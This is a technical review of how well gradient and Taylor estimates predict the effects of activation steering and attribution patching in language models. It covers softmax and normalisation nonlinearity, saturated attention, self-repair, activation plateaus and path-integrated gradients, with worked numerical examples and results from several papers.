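Some of these failures may come from using the loss as the score. In the invented model that chooses only between "great" and "awful", "great" starts at a probability of 0.10 and the gradient estimate of the logit difference is exact at every strength. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct word's probability, and the range of its linear estimate depends on which word is correct. With a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives a range of 4.5 if the correct word is "great" and 0.9 if it is "awful". A push at strength 1 therefore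 passes when "great" is correct and fails when "awful" is, although its effect on the logits is linear in both cases. A researcher who scores directions by logit differences could see a failure rate below 92%.

The author also checked attribution patching, which relies on the same first-order term. Across three model families, the estimate was between 23% and 47% of the measured effect. The real effects were therefore roughly two to four times as large as predicted, a range too wide for a single correction factor to fix.

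These percentages concern only the size of the effect, and the estimate may still rank directions correctly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives a partial example, since its first-order prediction uses the cosine between each direction and the mean difference instead of a gradient. Across 14 directions, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00, but in Gemma they were all too low.

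### Choosing a strength from the range

The linear range might also be a sensible guide for setting the steering strength, if it marks where steering is predictable. The forum post describes a test of this idea on an unlearning benchmark, where the goal is to make a model lose specific dangerous knowledge while keeping its general ability above a required floor. The standard recipe pushes along ten "forget" directions with a fixed multiplier. The test replaced that multiplier with the range computed at several tolerances.

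At every tolerance, the new recipe removed less of the dangerous knowledge than the standard one and let general ability fall below the floor, while the standard recipe kept it above. The multiplier that worked was 3.1 times the computed range at the loosest tolerance and 53.7 times at the tightest. The next larger multiplier in the benchmark, which was 25 to 430 times the range depending on the tolerance, also pushed general ability below the floor.

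A shorter push would explain why less knowledge was removed, but not the loss of general ability, since shorter pushes should do less damage. The post gives no reason for this loss. The range may vary from input to input, so that a few inputs received very long pushes, but this is a guess.

The range worked better for limiting an excessive push. The author steered a chat model towards three traits ("evil", sycophancy and hallucination), using 15 prompts per trait and a strength adapted to the range, and compared the answers with those from the strongest fixed multiplier. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, the adapted version was rated better on both effect and coherence for 37 of the 45 prompts. The count fell to 29 with the steered model itself as judge and to 21 with a small Mistral model. The strongest multiplier is also a weak baseline, since a push that large is likely to damage the text.

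Steering can still work outside the linear range, where the gradient no longer predicts the size of its effect. In the unlearning benchmark, it worked only far outside that range.

Computing ranges also uses up much of the compute that gradient estimates save, because the curvature and the third derivative each take about one more pass per direction. For 16,384 candidates and 100 prompts, that is over three million passes, more than the 1.6 million runs it takes to measure every effect at one strength. The range is therefore practical for a shortlist of directions, and the post recommends using it that way, as an extra column in a results table next to the strength that the researchers chose.

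### Are transformer blocks locally linear?

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) reports that linear models approximate transformer blocks (single layers of the network) well across several architectures and sizes. This result and the failures at strength 1 can both be true because they concern different quantities.

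Skifstad and colleagues first compared the Jacobians of a single block at different activations. If a block were exactly linear, its Jacobian would be the same everywhere. For each layer of Gemma-2-2B, they computed 50 Jacobians at activations from different prompts, with respect to the final token's activation only. They took the few directions each Jacobian amplifies most and scored how closely these matched between pairs of Jacobians. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the more strongly amplified directions. For unrelated prompts, it reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle layers. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers.

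Researchers often steer at middle layers, where 0.5 is a weak basis for assuming one fixed linear map. A high score also shows only that two Jacobians move activations within similar sets of directions, not that a given push has the same effect in both. The score uses the output directions $U$ and the amplification factors $\Sigma$ from the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, but ignores the input directions $V$. Two blocks with the same $U$ and $\Sigma$ but different $V$ would get a perfect score, although the same steering vector could produce quite different shifts in them. Even a Jacobian and its negative would score 1, although they turn every push into opposite shifts.

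The linear estimate can be poor at the network's output even if each block is nearly linear, because small errors can compound. Suppose that the linear map for each block understates the growth of a push by 5%. After 20 blocks, the real shift would be $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.7, times the predicted one. The linear estimate would then capture 38% of the shift, which is inside the 23–47% that the forum post reports for attribution patching. The 5% and the 20 blocks are invented, and in a real network errors in different blocks may cancel. If the score is a loss or a probability, it adds further nonlinearity.

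### How feedback corrects the errors

Skifstad and colleagues' second piece of evidence is a working steering method that relies on the linear approximation. They adapted the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method in control engineering for keeping a system close to a target while limiting the size of the corrections. Their version adjusts the final token's activation at every layer.

For each layer $k$, they compute a mean difference and scale it to a unit vector $v_k$. The quantity they control is the dot product of $v_k$ with the current activation $h_k$, which they treat as the amount of the concept present. The target $\beta_k^*$ is the length of the layer's mean difference times a number $\lambda$ chosen by the user. The push at each layer is

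$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k \cdot h_k)\, K_k v_k$$

The bracket is the gap between the target and the current amount. The matrix $K_k$ determines how to correct that gap, accounting for how later blocks will carry the push forward. Skifstad and colleagues compute these matrices once, from the blocks' Jacobians at the average activation for the desired behaviour. They reuse the matrices on every prompt, so they need the Jacobians to be similar across prompts.

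The method measures the gap again at every layer. Suppose the target requires a shift of 10 along $v_k$, and the linear map predicts that the next block will preserve it, but the block shrinks it to 6. An ordinary steering vector added at one layer leaves the shift at 6, while this method measures the missing 4 at the next layer and adds to the push. Because it can reach its target even when the linear prediction is wrong, its success is weak evidence about how accurate the prediction would be without correction.

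In the theory behind the controller, Skifstad and colleagues bound the distance between the steered activations and a reference path. Each block adds an error of at most $\tfrac{1}{2}L_k d_k^2$, where $d_k$ is the distance from the path at that layer and $L_k$ measures how quickly the block's Jacobian changes. This error passes through later blocks by way of $A_k - K_k$, where $A_k$ is the block's Jacobian and $K_k$ comes from the controller. If this matrix shrinks distances, earlier errors shrink too. Without a controller, $K_k$ is zero, so the errors pass through the Jacobians alone and may grow.

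In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the measured distance stayed below the bound at every layer. The test was not very demanding, because the researchers estimated the constants $L_k$ from the largest errors in sampled runs of the same kind. They also measured distances between activations and did not check whether the linear maps predict a logit difference.

The paper's toxicity experiments give some idea of what the Jacobians contribute beyond feedback. On Gemma-2-2B, a classifier marked 4.16% of the unsteered model's continuations as toxic. A simpler feedback controller, with the same targets but no Jacobians, reduced this to 0.80%, and the full method reduced it to 0.18%. On Llama-3-8B, the figures were 5.14%, 0.66% and 0.12%. Feedback therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but the Jacobians add a useful part. The full method also worsened perplexity on Gemma-2-2B, from 8.95 to 12.26.

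One could test the conflict directly by multiplying the Jacobians of all later blocks to predict how a single uncorrected push changes a logit difference, then comparing the prediction with the measured change at several strengths. The forum post comes closer to this test, and its results are a reason for caution.

### What happens beyond the range

Taylor terms describe only the beginning of the response curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive its whole shape in their simplified model, which has no later layers and no normalisation, so that the logits are a fixed matrix times the activation. Steering then changes every logit in exact proportion to the strength. For a mean-difference vector, the change in the logit of token $z$ is $\alpha M(z)$, apart from a constant that all tokens share. $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of $z$ in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts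 without it. The steered probability is therefore proportional to

$$p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

A token's probability rises as long as its $M$ is above the average $M$ of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. This average rises as steering shifts probability towards tokens with a high $M$. A token with a middling $M$ therefore becomes more likely at first, then less likely once the average exceeds its $M$.

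Suppose the vocabulary has three words: "joyful" with $M = 2$ and a starting probability of 0.01, "happy" with $M = 1$ and 0.09, and "the" with $M = 0$ and 0.90. The slope for "happy" is 0.08 per unit of strength.

| Strength | "happy", first-order estimate | "happy", actual | "joyful" and "happy" together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2.25 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
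| 6 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

With a tolerance of 0.5, the three-derivative formula gives a linear range of 1.15 for "happy". The word's probability peaks at a strength of 2.25, and the estimate has the wrong sign beyond 4.5, so its sign stays correct well after its size becomes inaccurate. The total probability of the two joyful words keeps rising throughout. The formula does not predict the reversal at 4.5 because the three derivatives describe the curve only near zero strength.

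The peak's location depends on the starting probabilities, which differ between prompts, so no single steering strength is best for all of them. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered real language models at the final layer, the tokens that came to dominate were generally those with the most extreme $M$. This pattern did not generally hold when they steered at earlier layers.

For full transformers, they prove what happens at very large strengths when the researcher steers every token position. Normalisation keeps the later layers' contribution bounded while $\alpha v$ grows without limit, so the logits approach

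$$\text{LN}(\pm v)\,W_U$$

with the sign of $\alpha$. The prompt no longer appears in this expression. Every score computed from the logits levels off at a value that depends only on the direction of $v$, whereas the gradient estimate goes on growing. The limit is also the logit-lens reading of the direction alone, so that reading is exact for pushes long enough to erase the prompt, which nobody wants to use.

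Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a practical way to choose the steering strength that doesn't use the linear range. The researcher first finds the strength at which the output visibly degenerates, for instance because a few tokens receive nearly all the probability, and then searches below it for the strongest expression of the concept that keeps cross-entropy within a fixed limit.

### Why the lengths of the vectors matter

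The size of the push at strength 1 depends on the length of $v$. If a researcher makes $v$ ten times as long, one-tenth of the strength gives the same push. The slope grows by a factor of 10, the curvature by 100 and the third derivative by 1,000, and the linear range in the first example falls from 1.53 to 0.153, even though the model hasn't changed. The 92% failure rate at strength 1 therefore applies to the vectors in that study and can't be applied to vectors of other lengths.

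The length of the push, $\alpha\lVert v\rVert$, removes this ambiguity, but it must be compared with something, most obviously the length of the activation $h$. If $v$ is perpendicular to $h$, a push one-tenth as long as $h$ turns the activation by about 6 degrees and lengthens it by 0.5%. A push as long as $h$ turns it by 45 degrees and lengthens it by 41%. A push ten times as long as $h$ turns it by 84 degrees, leaving little of the original direction. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* reports the common criticism that adding a vector changes the activation's length, which takes it outside the range the model normally produces and degrades the output. Some methods avoid this by rotating the activation instead. *Why Steering Works* (2026) likewise attributes the loss of coherent text mainly to pushes that leave the region of activations from which the model can generate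 valid text.

The size of a push can also be compared with the distance between activations that the model produces on real inputs. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) measures the distance $r$ from the current activation to the nearer of two average activations, one over requests the model should accept and one over requests it should refuse. It sets the strength to $r/\lVert s\rVert$, where $s$ is the steering vector, so the push always has length $r$. In *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering*, Bao (2026) instead draws steering factors from the model's activations during training.

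A push of natural length can still be far too weak. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* compared pairs of prompts, each with ten worked examples of a task. One prompt in each pair gave the right answers, and the other shuffled the same answers among the examples. The researchers averaged the outputs of selected attention heads over the correct prompts to get a steering vector, then added it to the shuffled prompts to restore the task. They used a coefficient of 15 for converting verbs to the past tense in Qwen and 10 for translating English into Spanish in Llama. The resulting pushes had lengths of 210.8 and 20.2, so the first was about ten times as long even though the coefficients were similar.

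The pushes were much longer than the natural difference between the two prompts' activations at the same layer. The researchers then shortened each push to the length of that difference. They scored effects as a fraction of the gain from replacing the final token's activation with the correct prompt's activation at the chosen layer and every later one.

| | Qwen, past tense | Llama, translation |
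|---|---|---|
| Length of the full push | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Median natural difference | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Ratio of the two | 77 | 26 |
| Effect at natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Effect at full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Straight-line prediction for full length | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The last row multiplies the effect at natural length by the ratio of lengths, assuming a linear response. In Qwen, the result matches the measured effect almost exactly, despite a 77-fold increase in length. In Llama, it is about half the measured effect. The comparison is crude because the small effects have only one or two significant digits and the lengths vary between prompts. Two points also can't rule out a curve that bends one way and then back. Still, they show that a push can be many times longer than natural while its average effect on a difference of log-probabilities stays roughly proportional to its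 length.

The natural difference is an unusually small unit of measurement here because the paired prompts contain the same words, so their activations are close together. The average activations for acceptable and harmful requests may be much further apart. Copying the correct prompt's activation into that one layer also had almost no effect, which suggests that the model doesn't rely on this layer and position alone to do the task. The researchers had also selected both settings because steering worked well there.

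Pushes this long can also make the direction matter less. In Qwen, the intended vector had an effect of 0.544, while three other vectors of the same length, including one made for a different task, had larger effects of 0.612 to 0.665. A random vector had an effect of 0.175. In Llama, however, the comparison vectors had effects of −0.316 to 0.085, far below the intended vector's 0.824.

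## Why does the measured effect depart from the estimate?

Several operations in a transformer respond differently to a large change than to a tiny one. The final normalisation and the softmax come between the last activation and the next-token probabilities, so they make the estimate inaccurate even if every layer before them is linear. The other causes are in the layers after the steered activation. Depending on the cause, the estimate is too high, too low or has the wrong sign.

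### The output softmax

Suppose steering raises one token's logit by 1 per unit of strength and doesn't change the other logits. The token starts with a probability $p$ of 0.01, so the initial slope of its probability is $p(1-p)$, or 0.0099. At strength 5, the linear estimate of the probability is 0.06. But steering multiplies the token's odds by $e^5$, about 148, so the actual probability is 0.60.

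The estimate is too low because the token starts out rare. The probability curve steepens until $p$ reaches 0.5 and then flattens, so the estimate is too high for a token that is already likely. For a token that starts at 0.90, the estimate is an impossible 1.35 and the actual probability is 0.999. The estimate can also have the wrong sign if a competing token gains faster, as "joyful" did against "happy" in the earlier example.

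If we score the log-probability instead, the error for the rare token changes direction. The gradient now overestimates the effect at strength 5, predicting a rise of 4.95 when the actual rise is 4.09.

A logit difference avoids both errors, because the constant that the log-softmax subtracts from every logit drops out.

The softmax also gives the same vector different effects at different positions. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that make a model better at mathematics. They added their last-layer vector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every position, but it mainly raised the probability of the word "To", almost entirely at the first token of the answer. They explain that the vector's effect depends on the model's existing logits. Putting "To" at the end of the prompt gave about three-quarters of the vector's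 gain in accuracy.

### A limit on the Taylor series

Adding more Taylor terms can't always repair the estimate. Sao (2026), in *Ghosts of Softmax*, derives a limit for training, where each step changes the model's weights. The derivation only needs each logit to change linearly along the step, so the same algebra applies to steering, with $\alpha$ as the size of the step. If token $k$'s logit starts at $z_k$ and has slope $a_k$, the log-probability of token $y$ is

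$$\log p_y(\alpha) = z_y + a_y\alpha - \log F(\alpha), \qquad F(\alpha) = \sum_k e^{z_k + a_k\alpha}$$

$F$ is positive at every real strength, but it is zero at some complex values of $\alpha$. Those values are the singularities here, and a Taylor series converges only up to the distance of the nearest singularity.

To see how near a zero can be, write $\alpha = u + iy$. Each term of $F$ is then an arrow in the complex plane at angle $a_k y$. Let $\Delta$ be the largest logit slope minus the smallest. If $\Delta|y|$ is less than $\pi$, all the arrows fit within less than a half-turn, so they cannot cancel. Every zero is therefore at least

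$$\frac{\pi}{\Delta}$$

away. With two tokens, the distance is exactly $\sqrt{\delta^2 + \pi^2}/\Delta$, where $\delta$ is the starting gap between their logits.

In the example of the rare token, all the other tokens have a slope of zero, so they can be treated as a single token. $\Delta$ is 1 and $\delta$ is about 4.6, which gives a general bound of 3.14 and an exact radius of 5.57. The series for the probability has the same radius, so it converges at strength 5, even though the first-order estimate there is ten times too low and the terms up to third order only reach 0.37. Inside the radius, the series gives the right answer if enough terms are included, but the first-order estimate can still be far off.

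Sao describes the bound as a limit on reliability, not a point of sudden failure. In tests on six small networks, accuracy never collapsed after a single training step shorter than the bound, and collapse typically began at one to ten times the bound. For a language model, $\Delta$ covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens with almost no probability, so the bound may be very cautious. It doesn't account for singularities from the layers that produce the logits. Logit differences don't contain $F$, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

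### Normalisation

Logit differences offer no protection against normalisation, which rescales the activation before the output matrix and again at the input of each attention and MLP module. Let $h$ have length 10 and let $v$ be a unit vector perpendicular to it. Leaving aside the constant factors that real models include, the component along $v$ after normalisation is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + 100}}$$

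Its slope at zero is 1/10, so at strength 10 the estimate is 1.0, while the true value is 0.71. At strength 30, the estimate is 3.0 and the true value is 0.95. The true value can never exceed 1, so the estimate gets worse as the strength increases.

The error changes sign if $v$ points partly against $h$, because adding $v$ then shortens the activation and normalisation scales the result up. The table gives the component perpendicular to $h$ after normalisation, for three unit vectors at strength 10.

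| Direction of $v$ | Estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 along $h$, 0.6 perpendicular | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Perpendicular to $h$ | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 against $h$, 0.6 perpendicular | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Normalisation can also reverse the sign of the effect, because a push weakens everything else the activation encodes. In the perpendicular case, the component along $h$ falls from 1 to 0.71 at strength 10. The gradient predicts no change in this component, because its slope at zero strength is zero. Suppose a logit difference equals this component plus 0.2 times the component along $v$. At strength 10, the estimate is a rise of 0.20, but the logit difference falls by 0.15. The effect is positive only up to a strength of about 4.2.

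There is some evidence that normalisation can weaken the effect of real steering vectors. Sinii and colleagues trained one vector per layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the vectors at layers 23 and 24 improved accuracy less than those at neighbouring layers. They traced the weakness to the normalisation at the input of layer 25.

Nanda suggested treating the divisor in the normalisation as a constant when computing the gradient. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) analysed this in *AtP\** for a toy model that only normalises. It usually improves the estimate when the new activation has the same length as the old one but points in a very different direction, and often worsens it when the change is small. It doesn't affect the estimate for a steering vector perpendicular to $h$, which is 1.0 either way in the example above.

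### Saturated attention

Each attention head also contains a softmax. The head computes the dot products of a query vector at one position with the key vectors at that position and earlier ones, and the softmax turns them into weights that set how much information the head takes from each position. When only one key changes, its weight follows the same S-curve as a probability.

Suppose an attention head gives 0.999 of its weight to one position, and a push lowers that position's dot product by 10. The gradient gives an estimated fall in weight of 0.01, but the actual fall is 0.96. The estimate is far too low because the softmax curve is almost flat where the gradient is taken. If the weight starts at 0.5, where the curve is steepest, the estimate for the same push is too high.

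Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, identified saturation as one of two ways attribution patching misses important components. To find the components with the largest effects, they ranked components by the size of the estimate and checked them in that order with real patches. Overestimating a component's effect leads to one unnecessary patch, but underestimating it is more serious because the researcher may never get far enough down the list to check that component.

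The correction for saturation recomputes the attention weights with the new query or key, then multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient with respect to them. This calculates the first nonlinear step, the softmax, exactly and linearises only the rest of the network. Correcting every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

### Paths that cancel

The second failure occurs when a component affects the output by several paths that nearly cancel, because a small error on one path can then cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose the component's direct effect through the residual stream is 10 and its indirect effect through later layers is −9, so the total is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. Overstating it by 20% gives −0.8, which has the wrong sign, and understating it by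 10% gives 1.9, almost twice the true effect.

Kramár and colleagues introduced GradDrop to catch such cases. It repeats the backward run once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates with a small rescaling. In the example with an estimate of 0.1, suppose the whole indirect effect passes through one layer of a 21-layer model. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, which raises the component's score to about 0.6. The component moves up the ranking, although its score is still below the true effect of 1.

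Among the neurons that GradDrop corrected most on one prompt pair, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which fits the explanation. A third had no direct effect, so any cancellation for that neuron must have been between indirect paths.

AtP\* is attribution patching with both corrections. In experiments on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues compared it with plain attribution patching and four methods that use only real patches:

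- **Iterative** patches components one at a time, in no informed order.
- **Subsampling** patches random sets of components, and scores each component by the average effect of sets that include it minus the average of sets that don't.
- **Blocks** patches fixed groups, then examines the members of the groups with the largest effects.
- **Hierarchical** does the same with groups inside larger groups.

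Plain attribution patching needed fewer forward runs than any of the four alternatives to find and verify the most important components, and the corrections improved it further by reducing misses. The attention correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. GradDrop's extra backward runs helped less in averages over many prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt often doesn't occur on another.

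The AtP\* paper also bounds the effects that AtP\* misses, using the random sets from subsampling. For each component outside the top 1,024, a statistical test checks whether its effect could be as large as a given threshold. The lowest threshold that the test rejects for all of these components is an upper bound on the largest missed effect, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%. The bound relies on the effects of separate components roughly adding up.

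The study is good evidence that gradients can rank small components, but weaker evidence that they can predict the effects of steering. It did not compare estimated effect sizes with true ones, and GradDrop takes absolute values, which discards the sign. The attention correction recomputes only the softmax directly after the patched query or key. A steering vector in the residual stream changes the inputs to many heads over many layers, so a full correction would mean rerunning most of the model.

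Attention may also matter less for some steering vectors. Sinii and colleagues added their vector for the next-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to different parts of the final block. Adding it to the queries or keys of any one head had little effect on accuracy, while adding it after attention kept over half of the gain. Saturated attention weights therefore probably explain little of that vector's departure from the estimate, but they could matter more for a vector added at an earlier layer, which passes through many more heads.

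### How large are the errors in newer models?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error sizes that the 2024 study left out, mainly for patches to attention heads. They averaged the absolute error of the estimates for the five components with the largest measured effects, and expressed it as a percentage of the range of measured effects. The tasks were choosing the right name in a sentence, completing a pair of numbers with a larger one, and recalling a fact.

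| Model | Names | Larger number | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8% |

The errors depend heavily on the task and aren't reliably smaller in larger models. Even when the errors are large, the estimates can rank attention heads fairly well. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the error was 51.7%, but Kendall's rank correlation over all heads was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual heads can still be badly misranked. In GPT-2, one head was ranked 27th instead of 7th because its estimate was 4.4 times too low.

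To find the source of the error, Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of an MLP neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the output score through the whole network. The output score's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Most of the curvature therefore comes from the layers downstream. Steering adds a vector directly to the residual stream, where there is no activation function, so all of its error has to arise in later layers.

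They conclude that AtP\* is incomplete because it corrects only local nonlinearity, but they left AtP\* out of their comparison. The criticism is only partly fair. AtP\*'s attention correction is local, but it recomputes the softmax exactly instead of relying on the softmax's curvature, and GradDrop handles paths through later layers. No one has yet tested which of the two approaches predicts effects better.

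### Later layers that compensate

When researchers disable part of a language model, the output often changes less than they expect, because later parts make up for some of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that, during factual recall, removing one attention layer's contribution caused another layer to compensate. It also found that late MLP layers push down the logit of the most likely token.

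*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary pretraining text. It found that self-repair was common but noisy and incomplete, and attributed part of it to normalisation and part to a small set of neurons that erase the output of earlier components.

The logit lens leaves out the later layers, so it misses self-repair. The gradient includes those layers' response to a tiny push, so it is wrong only if their response to a large push is not proportionally larger.

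For example, suppose that steering directly raises a logit difference by 1.0 per unit of strength and later layers reduce it by 0.7 per unit. The gradient gives the correct net slope of 0.3, and the estimate is exact as long as the later layers keep offsetting 70% of the direct effect. But if their response stops growing at strength 2, they offset only 1.4 at strength 5, and the effect is 3.6 instead of the estimated 1.5.

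Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide evidence for both parts of this explanation. They asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the answer, measured as the logit difference between "true" and "false" words. They varied the signal in these neurons on a scale $\lambda$, where +1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between the two.

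They then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the answer. Between +1 and −1, the contributions followed straight lines,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

where $\gamma_r$ is the slope for direction $r$ and $\text{own}_r$ is its contribution at the midpoint. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. For 52 of these it was negative, so they opposed the signal, and they did so in the unmodified model as well. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the responses at two values in between with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

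On this account, self-repair occurs because the later directions always oppose the signal, and removing the signal also removes their opposition. A gradient computed in the unmodified model would include that opposition. Past $\lambda = -1$, however, the responses levelled off. Strong steering often goes beyond the values that a model produces on its own, and there the estimate would assume too much opposition and come out too low.

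The study covers one task and one answer token, and it changed the value of one or two neurons rather than adding a vector to the whole activation. It selected the later directions because their output weights pointed to words about truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. It also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation tested. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because deleting a component's output can shorten the activation, which makes normalisation magnify the rest, whereas swapping in the opposite value may not change the length much.

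Later layers can also change the direction of the shift that steering causes. Sinii and colleagues added the same vector at every token and compared the resulting shifts at later layers. If those layers acted as one fixed linear map, the shifts would be identical across tokens. The average cosine similarity between each token's shift and the mean shift was at least 0.8 one layer later, then declined but stayed above 0.3, and rose again near the output. An estimate based on the mean shift will therefore be too high for some tokens and too low for others.

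### Activation plateaus

A push sometimes has almost no effect until it reaches a certain size, after which the output changes quickly. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) demonstrates this by gradually changing the activation after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's. The output barely changed for part of the way, then switched over a short distance. Randomly initialised models showed no such stable regions, and the boundaries between regions became sharper with more training and in larger models.

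These regions are much larger than the pieces of activation space formed by a network's individual gates. Moving between two prompts usually crossed only one boundary between regions but switched hundreds or thousands of gates. Each of these switches evidently has little effect on the output by itself.

A gradient taken inside a region where the slope is small underestimates the effect of any push that leaves the region. The estimated sign and ranking may also be wrong, since the slope inside the region need not reflect the slope beyond its boundary.

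The apparent width of a plateau depends on the measure. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) pushes activations towards random ones and records the step at which the layer 11 activation has moved a distance of 20. Distance is a better test of nonlinearity than KL divergence because it would grow linearly from the start in a linear network, while KL divergence always starts flat.

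Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) reported that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the push and the measurement. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore pushed at layer 2 and measured at the second-to-last layer. They rotated the activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length constant, so a change in length can't explain the result. They recorded the plateau-breaking angle, which is the smallest rotation that moved the later activation beyond a set distance.

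They found plateaus in six models, and the width depended on the direction. For concepts such as wealth and gender, they compared the two pure directions with mixtures of them. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the breaking angles for the pure directions, and let $\varphi$ set the proportions of the mixture. The mixture's breaking angle $\alpha$ roughly satisfied

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

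An exponent $p$ of 2 means the model is no more sensitive to pure directions than to mixtures of them, and a larger exponent means it resists mixtures more. The fitted value was about 2.3 for concept directions and close to 2 for random ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as error correction, in which the network suppresses small disturbances but lets through changes along the directions it uses for concepts.

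The difference is modest. If two pure directions have the same breaking angle, an exponent of 2.3 means that the sine of the breaking angle is about 5% larger for an equal mixture than for either direction alone. The result also concerns the distance between activations, which has no sign and may have little to do with a particular logit difference.

If ordinary steering vectors started on a plateau, a full-strength push would have much more effect than a linear extrapolation from a small push predicts. In the two task-vector tests described earlier, the full effect was at most about twice that prediction, so these tests show no sign of a large plateau.

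## Do curvature terms or extra gradient evaluations improve the estimate?

The gradient estimate treats the slope at the unsteered activation as constant throughout the push. Researchers can improve the estimate by measuring the slope at more points along the push or by adding a term for how fast the slope changes. Both corrections take extra compute, and in steering, researchers can instead simply run the model with the push and measure the effect.

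### Averaging gradients along the push

The steering effect is exactly the integral of the slope along the straight path from the unsteered activation to the steered one:

$$E(\alpha) = \int_0^\alpha \nabla m(h + s v)\cdot v \; ds$$

The effect equals $\alpha$ times the average slope along the path. The estimate therefore converges to the true effect as we average the gradient over more evenly spaced points. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced this method, called integrated gradients, in 2017 to explain the predictions of neural networks.

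The normalised component $\alpha/\sqrt{\alpha^2 + 100}$ from the earlier example shows how much the choice of points matters.

| Where the gradient is taken | Estimate at strength 10 | Estimate at strength 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the push | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| End of the push | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Midpoint | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Midpoints of ten equal parts | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| True effect | 0.71 | 0.95 |

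An estimate from a single gradient at the midpoint is almost exact at strength 10 but too low by nearly half at strength 30, where the average needs gradients at more points. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) notes that with $T$ gradients, the error shrinks as $1/T^2$ if they are taken at the midpoints of equal parts, but only as $1/T$ if they are taken at the ends, which requires just as much compute.

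A midpoint gradient applies to only one direction at one strength, because the point $h + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha v$ depends on both. With 16,384 candidates, a researcher would need a new forward and backward run for each candidate on every prompt. If a backward run takes as much compute as two forward runs, each candidate would take three times as much compute as running the model with the full push. For a next-token score, the run with the full push already gives the exact effect, so there is no reason to screen steering directions by averaging gradients.

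### Many components on one path

Path averaging saves compute when a single path serves many quantities at once. The main example is circuit discovery, the search for a small set of components and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) adapted integrated gradients to this search in a method called EAP-IG. It moves the token embeddings from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $m$ steps, and at each step one backward run gives the gradients for all components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes the score of component $c$ as

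$$\big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial a_c}$$

where $a_c(x)$ and $a_c(x')$ are its activations on the clean and corrupted prompts and $L_k$ is the output score at step $k$.

According to *MINAR* (2026), averaging $m$ gradients along the path takes $m$ times as long as using one gradient, but the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of components. Zhang and Wang timed both methods on all 32,491 connections in GPT-2, using 100 examples. The single gradient took 1.6 seconds and the path average took 4.9 seconds.

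A gradient at one end of the path can overestimate or underestimate the effect. When Syed and colleagues plotted measured effects against estimates, the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, so the estimates were typically about twice the real effects. For one outlying connection, they traced the score along the path and found that it rose steeply at first and then flattened. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a case where the score is flat near the clean prompt, so the gradient there underestimates an important connection.

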